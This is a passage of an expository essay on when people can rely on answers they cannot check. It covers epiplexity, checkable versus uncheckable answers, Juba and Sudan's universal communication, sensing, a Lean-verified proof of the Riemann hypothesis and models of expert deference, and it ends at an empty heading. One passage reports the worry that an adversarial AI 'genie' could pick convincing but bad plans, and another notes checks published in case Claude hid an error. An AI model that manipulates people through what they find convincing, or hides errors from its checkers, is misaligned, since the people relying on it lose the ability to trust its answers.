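Xu and colleagues limit how long the receiver may take to apply a rule, but not how long it takes to find one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the best rule may be impossible to find in practice. They propose a single time limit for both finding and applying a rule. They also separate the structure that a receiver with limited time can find in the data from the part she has to treat as random.

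Let T be the time limit and X the data. Among the programs that assign probabilities to X within that time, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprisal of the data under its probabilities. The sum is the length of the shortest description of the data that consists of a program plus whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues define its two parts as follows:

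- *Time-bounded entropy*: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that remains unpredictable.
- *Epiplexity*: S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program, which measures the structure the receiver can find.

Computers often produce random-looking bits by applying a fixed procedure to a short random seed. If a 256-bit seed generates a million bits, their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because someone with unlimited time could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for receivers with realistic limits, a good generator's output has time-bounded entropy close to its full length, here a million bits. The output's epiplexity is close to zero, since there is almost nothing to learn from it.

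Finzi and colleagues also measured both quantities in *cellular automata*, which are rows of black or white cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. Rule 15 produces simple, periodic patterns, which the models quickly learned to predict, so both quantities were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was negligible. On rule 54 the models kept improving with longer training, and both quantities were substantial.

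All three rules are equally easy to write down, and an ordinary computer could run any of them for 48 steps almost instantly. The results under rule 30 were random only for models that had to predict the final row directly. Whether an answer gives a receiver something new therefore depends on her methods as well as the question.

Epiplexity matters most to someone who receives many answers. The woman learns no general pattern from a single "yes" about two drugs, but a pharmacology student who sees answers about thousands of pairs might learn one that applies to new drugs. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure a receiver finds may be irrelevant to her next task. The structure may also be false, because a source that answered thousands of questions by a consistent but mistaken rule could give answers with as much epiplexity as correct ones.

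### Answers with and without a short check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, a number with 270 decimal digits, with the help of Claude and idle graphics processors. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, which have about 135 digits each. This takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in schools, and a phone can do it in much less than a second.

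Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it may be getting easier. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. At the end of November 2026 there were unconfirmed rumours that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claims (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). If everyone had a fast way to factor, telling someone the factors of a number would no longer convey knowledge in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues.

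Other answers are hard to find and have no known short check. Suppose a source claims that White can force a win from some position in a game like chess, played on a very large board. The rules determine whether this is true, but a forced win has to work against every defence. If Black has 30 moves available at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ defences. Some positions are easy, and one argument may cover many defences. But computer scientists generally believe that, in large enough games of this kind, some positions have no short written proof of who wins.

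A source can still be good at such questions. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and became better than any human player.

The measures in this section rate a right answer about the game about as useful as the right factors, since both give the receiver something she could not compute. This is reasonable, because if she wants to know who wins, a right answer tells her, whether or not she can check it. But the two answers depend very differently on the source's reliability.

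Suppose, as in Halpern and Pass's example, a receiver gets $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. If she is asked for the factors of a number, she multiplies the source's factors and passes if the product is wrong. If she is asked for the winner of a game, she repeats the source's answer because she believes the source is right nine times in ten. The table shows her expected payoff if multiplying takes negligible effort.

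| Source's actual reliability | Factors, checked | Winner of the game, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900.10 | $800 |
| 0.5 | $500.50 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $100.90 | −$800 |

With the factors, she always does better than passing, even if the source is usually wrong. The answer about the game helps her only if her belief about the source is roughly right. It therefore deserves as much credit as the factors for saving her work only if the source is reliable, and she can count on that saving only if she has good reason to think the source is reliable.

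None of these measures gives the receiver such a reason. Goldwasser and colleagues define knowledge for a given source, and even give the simulator a copy of the source's program. By their test, a source that was always wrong about a hard yes-or-no question would convey knowledge, since the receiver could not have produced its answers herself. V-information depends on the true joint distribution of answers and facts. Halpern and Pass start from the receiver's beliefs about programs, as Good's theorem starts from her beliefs about the world.

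Whether the woman with the leaflets has a short check depends on the answer. If the chatbot answers "no" and names the page with the warning, she can turn to that page. A "yes" means there is no warning on any of the forty pages, and she would have to understand them all to confirm it.

Suppose she was 95% sure that the painkiller was safe and was about to take it. With the payoffs used earlier, the source with q = 0.9 was worth 0.31 to her when she could not check its answers. If she can check every "no" and ignore the false ones, it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.405. If she had instead thought the painkiller was as likely to be unsafe as safe, she would not have taken it anyway, so confirming a "no" would gain her nothing. To take it, she would need a "yes" she could rely on, and she has no quick way to check a "yes".

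## The view that a message is useful only if the receiver can detect failure

The "yes" the woman receives is not useful under the strictest of the five criteria, because she cannot detect a failure before she swallows the tablet. The main argument for this view comes from theorems about a receiver who doesn't know what language the source speaks.

Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagine an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, with whom she shares no language, by radio. Bob may be unable to tell whether he has understood her. If he mixed up her words for "left" and "right", and for every other pair of opposites that depends on them, the conversation could still make perfect sense to both. Juba and Sudan therefore give Bob a goal and ask whether he achieves it, rather than whether he translates Alice correctly.

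Bob wants to answer yes-or-no questions that are too hard for him, such as whether his computer has a virus. He has the same limited computing power as the receiver in the theory of zero-knowledge proofs, while Alice's is unlimited. Bob must be right with probability at least 2/3, and he can raise that probability by repeating the exchange and taking the majority answer.

Juba and Sudan define two terms for a given type of question:

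- *Helpful*: Alice is helpful if some receiver with Bob's limits could use her to answer every question of that type, whatever messages she had exchanged before.
- *Universal*: Bob is universal if he can answer every question of that type with any helpful Alice, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. He must also be unlikely to give a wrong answer with any Alice at all, helpful or not.

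Alice easily counts as helpful, because she only has to be useful to somebody. The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer if it lands heads. Someone who knew the result of one toss could learn something from her, but Bob could not.

### Questioning a source instead of reading a proof

Whether Bob can be universal depends on whether the questions belong to a class called *PSPACE*. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Deciding who wins a large board game is in PSPACE if the rules limit the number of moves in the same way. A program can work through one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

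A written proof that White can force a win might have to cover an astronomical number of defences. In an *interactive proof*, the receiver questions the source instead of reading a full written proof. The questions are random, so the source could not have predicted them when it gave its earlier answers.

For example, suppose a source claims to know the sum of f(x, y) = x + y − xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The sum is 3. The receiver could add up four cases, but a formula with 100 such variables would have about 10³⁰ cases.

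1. The source sends a formula for the sum over y alone, g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which simplifies to x + 1. The receiver checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 5. The source now has to defend the claim that g(5) = 6.
3. The source sends h(y) = f(5, y), which simplifies to 5 − 4y. She checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6.
4. She picks a random value for y, say 3, and works out f(5, 3) herself. It is −7, and so is h(3), so she accepts.

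A source that claimed the sum was 4 would have to send a different formula in step 1, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always leaves the source with another false claim to defend. Here the claim is that g(5) is 11. By the last step, the source has to misstate the value of f at a single point, and the receiver can calculate that value. Each round removes one variable, so a formula with 100 variables takes only 100 rounds.

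In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues to extend this method to every problem in PSPACE. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof.

### Bob succeeds with every helpful Alice for problems in PSPACE

Juba and Sudan's positive theorem concerns the hardest problems in PSPACE, into which a computer can quickly translate all the others. For any such problem, they construct a universal Bob:

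1. Bob lists all possible programs for talking to Alice. Each one is a guess about how to phrase questions to her and interpret her replies.
2. He takes a program from the list, sets a time limit, and supposes that the answer to his question is "yes".
3. He asks for an interactive proof of that answer. Working out what an honest prover would reply is itself a problem in PSPACE, so Bob can translate it into questions of the type Alice answers and put them to her through the program.
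4. If the proof succeeds in most of many repetitions, he gives the answer and stops. If not, he tries "no", then other programs and longer time limits.

Bob also runs a slow program that solves the problem without Alice, so that he eventually stops even if she is no help.

A wrong guess about Alice's language wastes time but is very unlikely to produce a wrong answer, because a false claim almost always fails an interactive proof, whatever the replies. If Alice is helpful, some program on the list works with her, and Bob eventually reaches it. The number of programs he has to try first does not depend on the length of his question.

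Bob trusts Alice but doesn't understand her. Juba and Sudan found that he can answer the same class of questions as the receiver in an ordinary interactive proof, who understands the source but doesn't trust it.

### Outside PSPACE, some helpful Alice misleads him

Their negative theorem is that for any problem outside PSPACE, every Bob fails with some helpful Alice. The theorem requires the class of possible Alices to include every efficient translation of each Alice's language.

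1. Suppose Bob succeeded with every helpful Alice and was also unlikely to be wrong with any other. A computer with limited memory could then search for the messages most likely to make him stop soon, and see what answer he gave. Since no messages can mislead him, the answer would be right, and the problem would be in PSPACE after all. So if the problem is outside PSPACE, some Alice can mislead Bob on some question.
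2. This Alice may not be helpful. But suppose the longest message Bob sends her while she misleads him has 500 characters. Juba and Sudan construct another Alice, who gives the same misleading replies to messages of up to 500 characters and truthful ones to any message that starts with 501 zeros. She is helpful, because a receiver who knew about the zeros could get every answer from her. Bob never sends them, so she misleads him.

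Juba and Sudan suggest that detecting viruses and filtering spam may in general be problems of this kind, because no program can solve them in every case.

### The cost of trying every interpretation

Even within PSPACE, Bob may need an impractical amount of time. There are about 2ᵏ programs of k bits, so his search takes time exponential in the length of the shortest program that works with Alice. Juba and Sudan prove that no universal Bob can avoid this exponential time, unless he could have solved the problems without her. They imagine a class of Alices, each of whom ignores any message that does not start with her own password. With an 80-bit password and a million attempts a second, trying every password would take about 38 billion years.

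Juba and Sudan also consider an Alice who is not all-powerful. In problems where a "yes" has short evidence that Bob can check, she can find that evidence for only some questions. Bob can still learn to get evidence from her for a reasonable share of his questions, though he again has to search through possible translations.

### Sensing

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan extend these ideas to goals of any kind. They call the receiver the *user* and the source the *server*, and add an environment that both can affect. An imaginary *referee* watches the environment and decides whether the user has achieved the goal. If someone wants to print a letter, for example, the printer is the server, and the referee looks at the page that comes out. The user may be unable to see what the referee sees.

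*Sensing* is the receiver's ability to tell from the exchange whether she is achieving her goal. Goldreich and colleagues represent it as a signal, positive or negative, that she computes from what she can observe. A good signal meets two conditions:

- *Safety*: if she is failing, the signal turns negative.
- *Viability*: with at least one suitable source, she can get a signal that stays positive, apart from a limited period at the start.

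Juba points out in *Compatibility among Diversity* that neither safety nor viability is useful alone. A signal that is always positive is viable but not safe, and one that is always negative does the reverse. Bob's interactive proof meets both conditions because false claims almost always fail it and he can get a successful proof from any helpful Alice.

Goldreich and colleagues give an example with two printers. One prints each bit unchanged, and the other prints the opposite bit. Each works perfectly with the right software, but no strategy works with both if the user never learns what was printed. A user who can see the output can start by sending the bits unchanged, then switch to reversing them if the first one comes out wrong.

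The woman was in a similar position when she did not know whether the chatbot had answered "is it safe?" or "is there a risk?". Its "yes" had a reliability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If she believes the answer with probability t and reverses it otherwise, she is right with probability 0.1 + 0.8t in the first case and 0.9 − 0.8t in the second. The highest probability she can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin. Suppose she first asks, in the same words, about two drugs that she already knows are safe together. If the reply is "yes", she believes the chatbot's next answer, and if it is "no", she reverses it. She is then right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in both cases.

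Goldreich and colleagues call this kind of test *exploration* and show that it can make it easier to find a strategy that works. But it protects her only if the chatbot treats the test like the real question. If the Alice who misled Bob answered short questions correctly and longer ones wrongly, she would pass any number of short tests.

Goldreich and colleagues' main theorem gives a sufficient condition for overcoming such misunderstandings. Suppose that for each source in some class, the receiver has a strategy that works with it, and a signal that is viable with that source and safe with every source in the class. If she can list the strategies, she can achieve her goal with any source in the class by trying them in turn and dropping each one when its signal turns negative. Goldreich and colleagues do not recommend this procedure, because it is so slow. Their practical conclusion is that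 designers should give users a way to sense progress.

It also helps if the receiver can reset the source, as a chatbot's user does by starting a new conversation. A source that remembers earlier questions can adapt its false answers to them. If each answer depends only on the current question, the receiver can check answers to some problems that computer scientists believe lie outside PSPACE.

### Where sensing is necessary and where it is not

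Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is necessary for *one-shot goals*, where the exchange ends and the referee judges the result once. The receiver has to decide when to stop. If her strategy succeeds with every source in a class, it almost never stops before achieving the goal, so stopping is itself a safe and viable signal. If the class includes every helpful source, this signal must also be safe with sources that help nobody. Otherwise, as in the proof about Alice, someone could combine a helpful source with an unhelpful one that fools her. The combined source would be in the class, and she would fail with it.

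Sensing is not necessary for some goals that go on forever. Suppose a receiver gets a new page to print every day, and a day succeeds if at least one correct copy comes out, whatever else the printer produces. She achieves her goal if only a finite number of days fail. She doesn't know which format the printer needs and never sees its output. On the first day she sends the page in the first format on her list, on the second day in the first two formats, and so on. If the printer needs the seventh format, she fails for six days and succeeds every day after that, without finding out which format worked.

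This works because wrong copies do no harm and she can fail any finite number of times. Goldreich and colleagues show that with a strong enough form of sensing, she could also limit the number of failures. The woman with the headache, however, has a one-shot goal, and she can't both take the tablet and leave it in the packet.

### The assumption that the receiver must succeed with every source

These theorems allow an answer to be useful even when the receiver has no way to check it. Someone who reads a reliable thermometer to learn the temperature and then stops also has a one-shot goal. If the thermometer is the only source in the class, "I have read it" is a safe signal, because the reading is almost always right. The theorem about one-shot goals holds for her without requiring her to check anything.

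Sensing is a demanding requirement only when the receiver must succeed with every source in a broad class. The proof about Alice depends on this condition because it constructs a source to mislead a particular Bob. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) proves, under a similar assumption, that a receiver can achieve a goal with every helpful source only if there is a related goal that is enough for her purposes and that she can verify. For the woman, such a goal could be "the pharmacist confirms it", which she could check with a phone call and which would give her a safe and viable signal.

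Bayesians can object that she should weigh each possible source by how likely she is to meet it, and has no reason to prepare for all of them. Suppose 99 in 100 of the chatbots she might be using have a reliability of 0.95, and the other one is always wrong. Their average reliability is 0.9405. With an even prior and the payoffs used earlier, acting on a "yes" is worth 5 × 0.9405 − 4.5 = 0.2025 to her on average, even though she can check nothing. Her strategy fails with the bad chatbot, where it is worth −4.5, but its average value is positive as long as fewer than one chatbot in 19 is always wrong.

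This reply refutes the view that an answer is useful only if the receiver can detect failure, because an unchecked answer can be useful on average. But the receiver needs to be roughly right about how common bad sources are, while the guarantee Bob gets from his interactive proof does not depend on any such estimate.

Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, combine the two approaches. They give the source a probability distribution Q over the kinds of receiver it is designed to serve, and the receiver a distribution P over the kinds of receiver she thinks it serves. The agreement between them is

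α = Σ min(P(r), Q(r))

where r ranges over the ways a receiver might communicate. Suppose there are four formats. The receiver gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the source's distribution is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then α = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4.

The receiver picks formats at random from a distribution P instead of going through a fixed list. Juba and Sudan prove that the time she needs grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/α, provided the source works quickly with the receivers it was designed for. For example, printers that use the PostScript language may expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". These ten characters are 80 bits long, as long as the password that would take billions of years to find, but a receiver who knows about PostScript might try them first. If she is undecided between two distributions, she can give each half the weight, which increases her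 time by only a constant factor.

A good prior therefore greatly shortens the search. But Juba and Sudan's receiver demands an interactive proof before she accepts an answer, so a bad prior lengthens her search without making her accept wrong answers. The woman who relies on her prior alone has no such protection. If one chatbot in ten were always wrong and she thought it was one in a hundred, she would lose 0.225 on average by acting on a "yes", when she expected to gain 0.2025.

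### The NP genie

A source could make checking easier by giving only answers that come with evidence. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers questions only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Once people know where to look, the evidence makes the answer clear to every competent person who examines it, so nobody has to trust the genie. The name comes from NP, the class of problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One of Aaronson's questions for the genie is where the remains of Malaysia Flight 370 are. Searching the ocean might take years, but a team with the right coordinates could go and look.

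As with the leaflets, the genie could support a "no" more easily than a "yes". To support a "yes", it might point to a trial in which many people took both drugs, but the woman would need some training to judge the trial.

Aaronson adds that if the genie gave no evidence, people would learn that no such evidence exists. This inference seems to require trusting the genie again, because a lazy or dishonest genie could also stay silent, and nobody could tell the difference.

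Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, commenting on Aaronson's post, raised the problem that people are poor at checking answers. If someone asked the genie for a plan to solve climate change that people would expect to work, it could choose any convincing plan, including a bad one. He suspected that an adversarial genie would be far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia. In terms of sensing, human judgment may not be a safe signal when the source knows what people find convincing.

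Ernest Davis, a reader, suggested asking the genie for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 500 pages. Aaronson replied to another reader that mathematics has an advantage here, because there is a mechanical way to check a full proof.

### A proof that no one can read through

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

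When Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude on 20 November 2026, he posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years.

Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day because nobody had to read it. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called the *kernel* checks each step. The kernel uses no information about who wrote the proof or why it should work, so Claude's reliability does not affect the result. Its signal is safe with any source, if the kernel has no bugs, and viable because a correct proof passes. Unlike Bob, the people who ran the kernel did not have to guess the source's language, since the proof was already in Lean.

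*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on 21 November. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and produced the same exported proof file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks of all 175,187 files. Lean's kernel accepted every file, as did nanoda, an independently written kernel that checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

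A reader who accepts the proof on this basis still has to trust three things.

The kernel confirms that the code proves a formal statement in Lean, but not that this statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones. For example, in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, dividing any number by zero gives zero. A careless statement could therefore be easy to prove for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. People have to rule this out by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof. The statement came from an earlier project, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities add that experts had vetted it carefully, and that two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's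 code proves exactly this statement.

The reader also trusts the checker. A kernel is a program, and a bug could let an invalid step through, so the communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. The same invalid step would have to get past all of them. Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, but he published his scripts so that anyone who suspects Claude of hiding an error can repeat the checks without it.

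Finally, the reader trusts that Lean's axioms are consistent. If they contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. No checker can rule this out, because it takes the axioms as given. A checker can only confirm that nobody has added new ones, and Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians make comparable assumptions in ordinary proofs.

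None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages long, and parts of the argument still had to be written up. He also checked a shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, which a determined reader might read in a month.

Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, but most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have not run them and believe it because they trust the people who did.

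## Whether trust in the source can take the place of checking

People who accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without running the checkers can say that they trust those who did, and the woman with the headache could say that she trusts her chatbot. Whether such trust justifies accepting an answer depends on what it means to trust a source, and on how someone who cannot check the answer could have good reason to trust its source.

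### Sources that doubt their own expertise

The simplest account is that a receiver who trusts a source adopts its opinions. If a forecaster she trusts gives rain a probability of 0.7, her own probability becomes 0.7. Philosophers call this principle *Reflection*. Let π be the receiver's probabilities and P the source's, whatever they turn out to be. Reflection requires that, for any set of probabilities ρ the source might hold,

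π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

where the dot stands for any claim.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why Reflection fails for a source that may doubt its own expertise. Suppose the woman wants to follow either her doctor or her pharmacist, whichever knows more about drug interactions, but she doesn't know which one does. The pharmacist is 80% confident of being the expert. If the woman supposes that the pharmacist is the expert, she must be certain of it under that supposition. But Reflection tells her to adopt all the pharmacist's opinions, including the 80%, and she cannot do both. This is a serious fault, because good experts often have such doubts and people still seem right to trust them.

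A popular repair, *New Reflection*, tells the receiver to adopt the opinions the source would have after learning that it is the expert:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

The pharmacist would then be certain too, so the contradiction disappears. But New Reflection allows a receiver to defer to a source she knows to be wrong. Suppose that whichever of the two is the expert sees only a 20% chance of being the expert, and thinks the other probably is. The woman considers the two equally likely to be the expert. She satisfies New Reflection, because either of them would become certain on learning who the expert is. Yet if she let the expert place an even-money bet on who the expert is, the expert would choose the other person and lose every time. Dorst and colleagues call such a source an anti-expert.

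### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that a receiver defers to a source if, for any decision, she would rather have it made with the source's probabilities than with her own. The decision still serves her goals, and only the probabilities change. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. For every quantity Z and every threshold t,

E[Z | S(Z) ≥ t] ≥ t

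Here S(Z) is the source's estimate of Z, and E is the receiver's own expectation. If she learns only that the source's estimate is at least t, her own estimate must also become at least t. The condition also covers claims, since we can treat a claim as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

The anti-expert fails this test. Let Z be 1 if the pharmacist is the expert and 0 if the doctor is. The expert's estimate of Z reaches 0.8 only when the doctor is the expert, and then Z is 0. A modest expert, who is not certain of being the expert, can pass. Suppose the doctor would be 90% sure of being the expert if the doctor were the expert, and the pharmacist would be 80% sure if the pharmacist were. The expert would then win every even-money bet on which of them is the expert, so the woman would do well to let the expert decide.

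The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of claims. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a version about probabilities, including conditional ones, would be enough, but two of his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In it, the receiver assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. She expects 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so she would decline. The source would accept the bet under any of the three opinions it might hold. She meets the weaker condition but would not want the source to decide for her.

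Total Trust is also equivalent to the receiver expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own by every reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues count a measure as reasonable if it rewards honesty, as a rule for paying weather forecasters does when they expect to earn the most by reporting their real estimates.

The word "every" matters because a source can score better than the woman's prior on some measures without earning her total trust. Suppose she has an even prior and thinks that a chatbot is right nine times in ten, but it always claims to be 99% sure. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, she expects the chatbot to score 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.098, against 0.25 for her own prior. By average surprisal, the chatbot scores 0.677 bits and she scores 1 bit. Lower is better, so the chatbot does better on both measures. But when it gives "safe"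 a probability of 0.99, her own probability after hearing the answer is only 0.9, so she does not totally trust it. If a bad interaction meant a loss of 19 instead of 9, she should take the tablet only above a probability of 0.95. If she used the chatbot's 99%, she would take it after every "yes" and lose 1 each time on average.

### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

Most trust is limited to certain topics. Someone may rely on a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. When trust is limited, a receiver can totally trust a source without adopting its probabilities, even if the source has no doubts about its own expertise.

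Suppose another Alice, a weather forecaster, always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. The receiver expects her forecasts to turn out as follows over 200 days.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 25% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 80 of the 200 days, so the receiver's prior for rain is 40%. If Alice announces 75%, the receiver's probability rises to 70%, which violates Reflection. But Alice announces at least 75% on 60 days, and it rains on 45 of them, or 75%. She announces at most 25% on the other 140 days, and it rains on 35 of them, or 25%. The receiver therefore totally trusts Alice about rain.

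For a yes-or-no question, it is easy to see why this makes Alice's decisions worth having. Suppose a bet on rain gains 1 − t if it rains and loses t if it does not, so that it is worth taking only when the probability of rain is above t. If t is higher than the receiver's prior, she would not bet on her own. If Alice decides, with A as her forecast, the receiver can expect to gain

P(A ≥ t) × [P(rain | A ≥ t) − t]

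Under Total Trust, the part in brackets is never negative. A similar argument works for values of t below the prior. For questions with more than two answers, Dorst and colleagues proved that preferring the source's decisions on a topic implies Total Trust on that topic. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

The next table gives the receiver's expected gain over the 200 days if she uses her prior, lets Alice decide, or hears the forecast and then decides for herself.

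| Threshold t | Using her prior | Alice decides | She decides after hearing Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 27 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Letting Alice decide is better than using the prior, but hearing her forecast and then deciding is at least as good as letting her decide. At t = 0.72, Alice would bet on the days when she gives rain a 75% chance. The receiver would not, because she knows that it rains on only 70% of those days.

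All these figures are the receiver's own expectations, and Alice's real record might be quite different. Total Trust describes the receiver's opinion of a source, not how the source earned it, so someone convinced that a worthless source is excellent can totally trust it. Roussos (2020) makes a similar point in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. A common definition of an expert is someone whose probabilities a person adopts on learning them, and he remarks that this definition is not much help in identifying experts.

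### Learning from checked answers

A receiver can judge a source by earlier answers that she was able to check. The chatbot whose reliability was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 gave the woman 0 bits at first, but one test on drugs she already knew about gave her a 0.82 probability of being right about the next question. With an even prior about that question, the chatbot's next answer therefore carries 1 − h(0.82) = 0.320 bits, though she has not checked it. If the first checked answer was right, a second right answer would raise this to 0.501 bits and a third to 0.528, close to the 0.531 she would get if she knew its reliability was 0.9. One right answer and one wrong one would return it to 0 bits.

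More checks could never persuade her to take the tablet, because she needs a reliability above 0.9 and has ruled out any value that high. Suppose instead that she starts by thinking every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n right answers and no wrong ones, she should expect a reliability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). This passes 0.9 at the ninth right answer, and she could then act on a "yes".

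### How many checks are enough?

That calculation depends on her prior over reliability, which could be badly wrong. Statisticians have a rule that needs no prior. If a source's error rate is e and its errors are independent, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3. So if someone checks n answers and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

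| Answers checked, all right | 3/n | Exact 95% bound | Expected reliability, even prior over q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 0.917 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.969 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 0.990 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.997 |

The 95% means that a source with an error rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, not that there is a 95% chance that this source's error rate is below the bound. The difference matters when a receiver picks a source for its perfect record. Of 1,000 sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, about 42 would get 30 answers in a row right by luck.

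The rule also assumes that the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones. The chatbot that was always right about common drugs and always wrong about rare ones could pass a thousand checks on common drugs, giving a bound of 0.3%, and still get every question about a rare drug wrong. If a share u of the unchecked questions are of a kind nobody has checked, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about (1 − u) × 3/n + u. With 300 checks and u = 5%, the bound is about 6%, and more checks of the old kind could not bring it below 5%.

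This assumption is often doubtful, because people tend to check the answers that are easy to check. The woman could satisfy it by writing down every question she asks the chatbot and having a pharmacist check the answers to a random selection. For tonight's question, though, she needs a record that already exists. She can use such a record instead of checking the latest answer only because somebody has checked others like it.

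### How a novice can judge an expert

Few people have checked enough of their doctor's answers to judge how reliable the doctor is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree when she cannot judge the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, signs of interests or biases, and track records.

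Goldman distinguishes between *esoteric* statements, which a novice cannot assess from her own knowledge, and *exoteric* ones, which she may be able to assess immediately or later. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, but some claims become easy to check with time. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. A record of correct predictions gives her some reason to trust the astronomer about claims she can never check, provided they call for the same skills.

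A novice can also learn something from a debate between two experts, even if she cannot follow it. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He is more cautious about quick and smooth replies, because practised debaters can give them without knowing the subject better. Speed and smoothness are an even worse guide with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent answer in seconds whether or not it is right.

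The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have her own reasons to believe the expert's reasons are good. This seems right, and evidence about a source can also count against it. In one of Goldman's examples, someone in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. They have some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the stranger is blindfolded.

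It is less clear how much such evidence can help a novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that trying to settle the issue oneself is unpromising, but also doubts that novices can reliably reach better justified judgments by assessing the experts. Credentials depend on the judgment of other experts, so a novice who relies on credentials still has to trust someone. The woman can reasonably trust a pharmacist partly because an examiner, who could check the answers, once tested the pharmacist on many questions like hers.

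### AI systems' records

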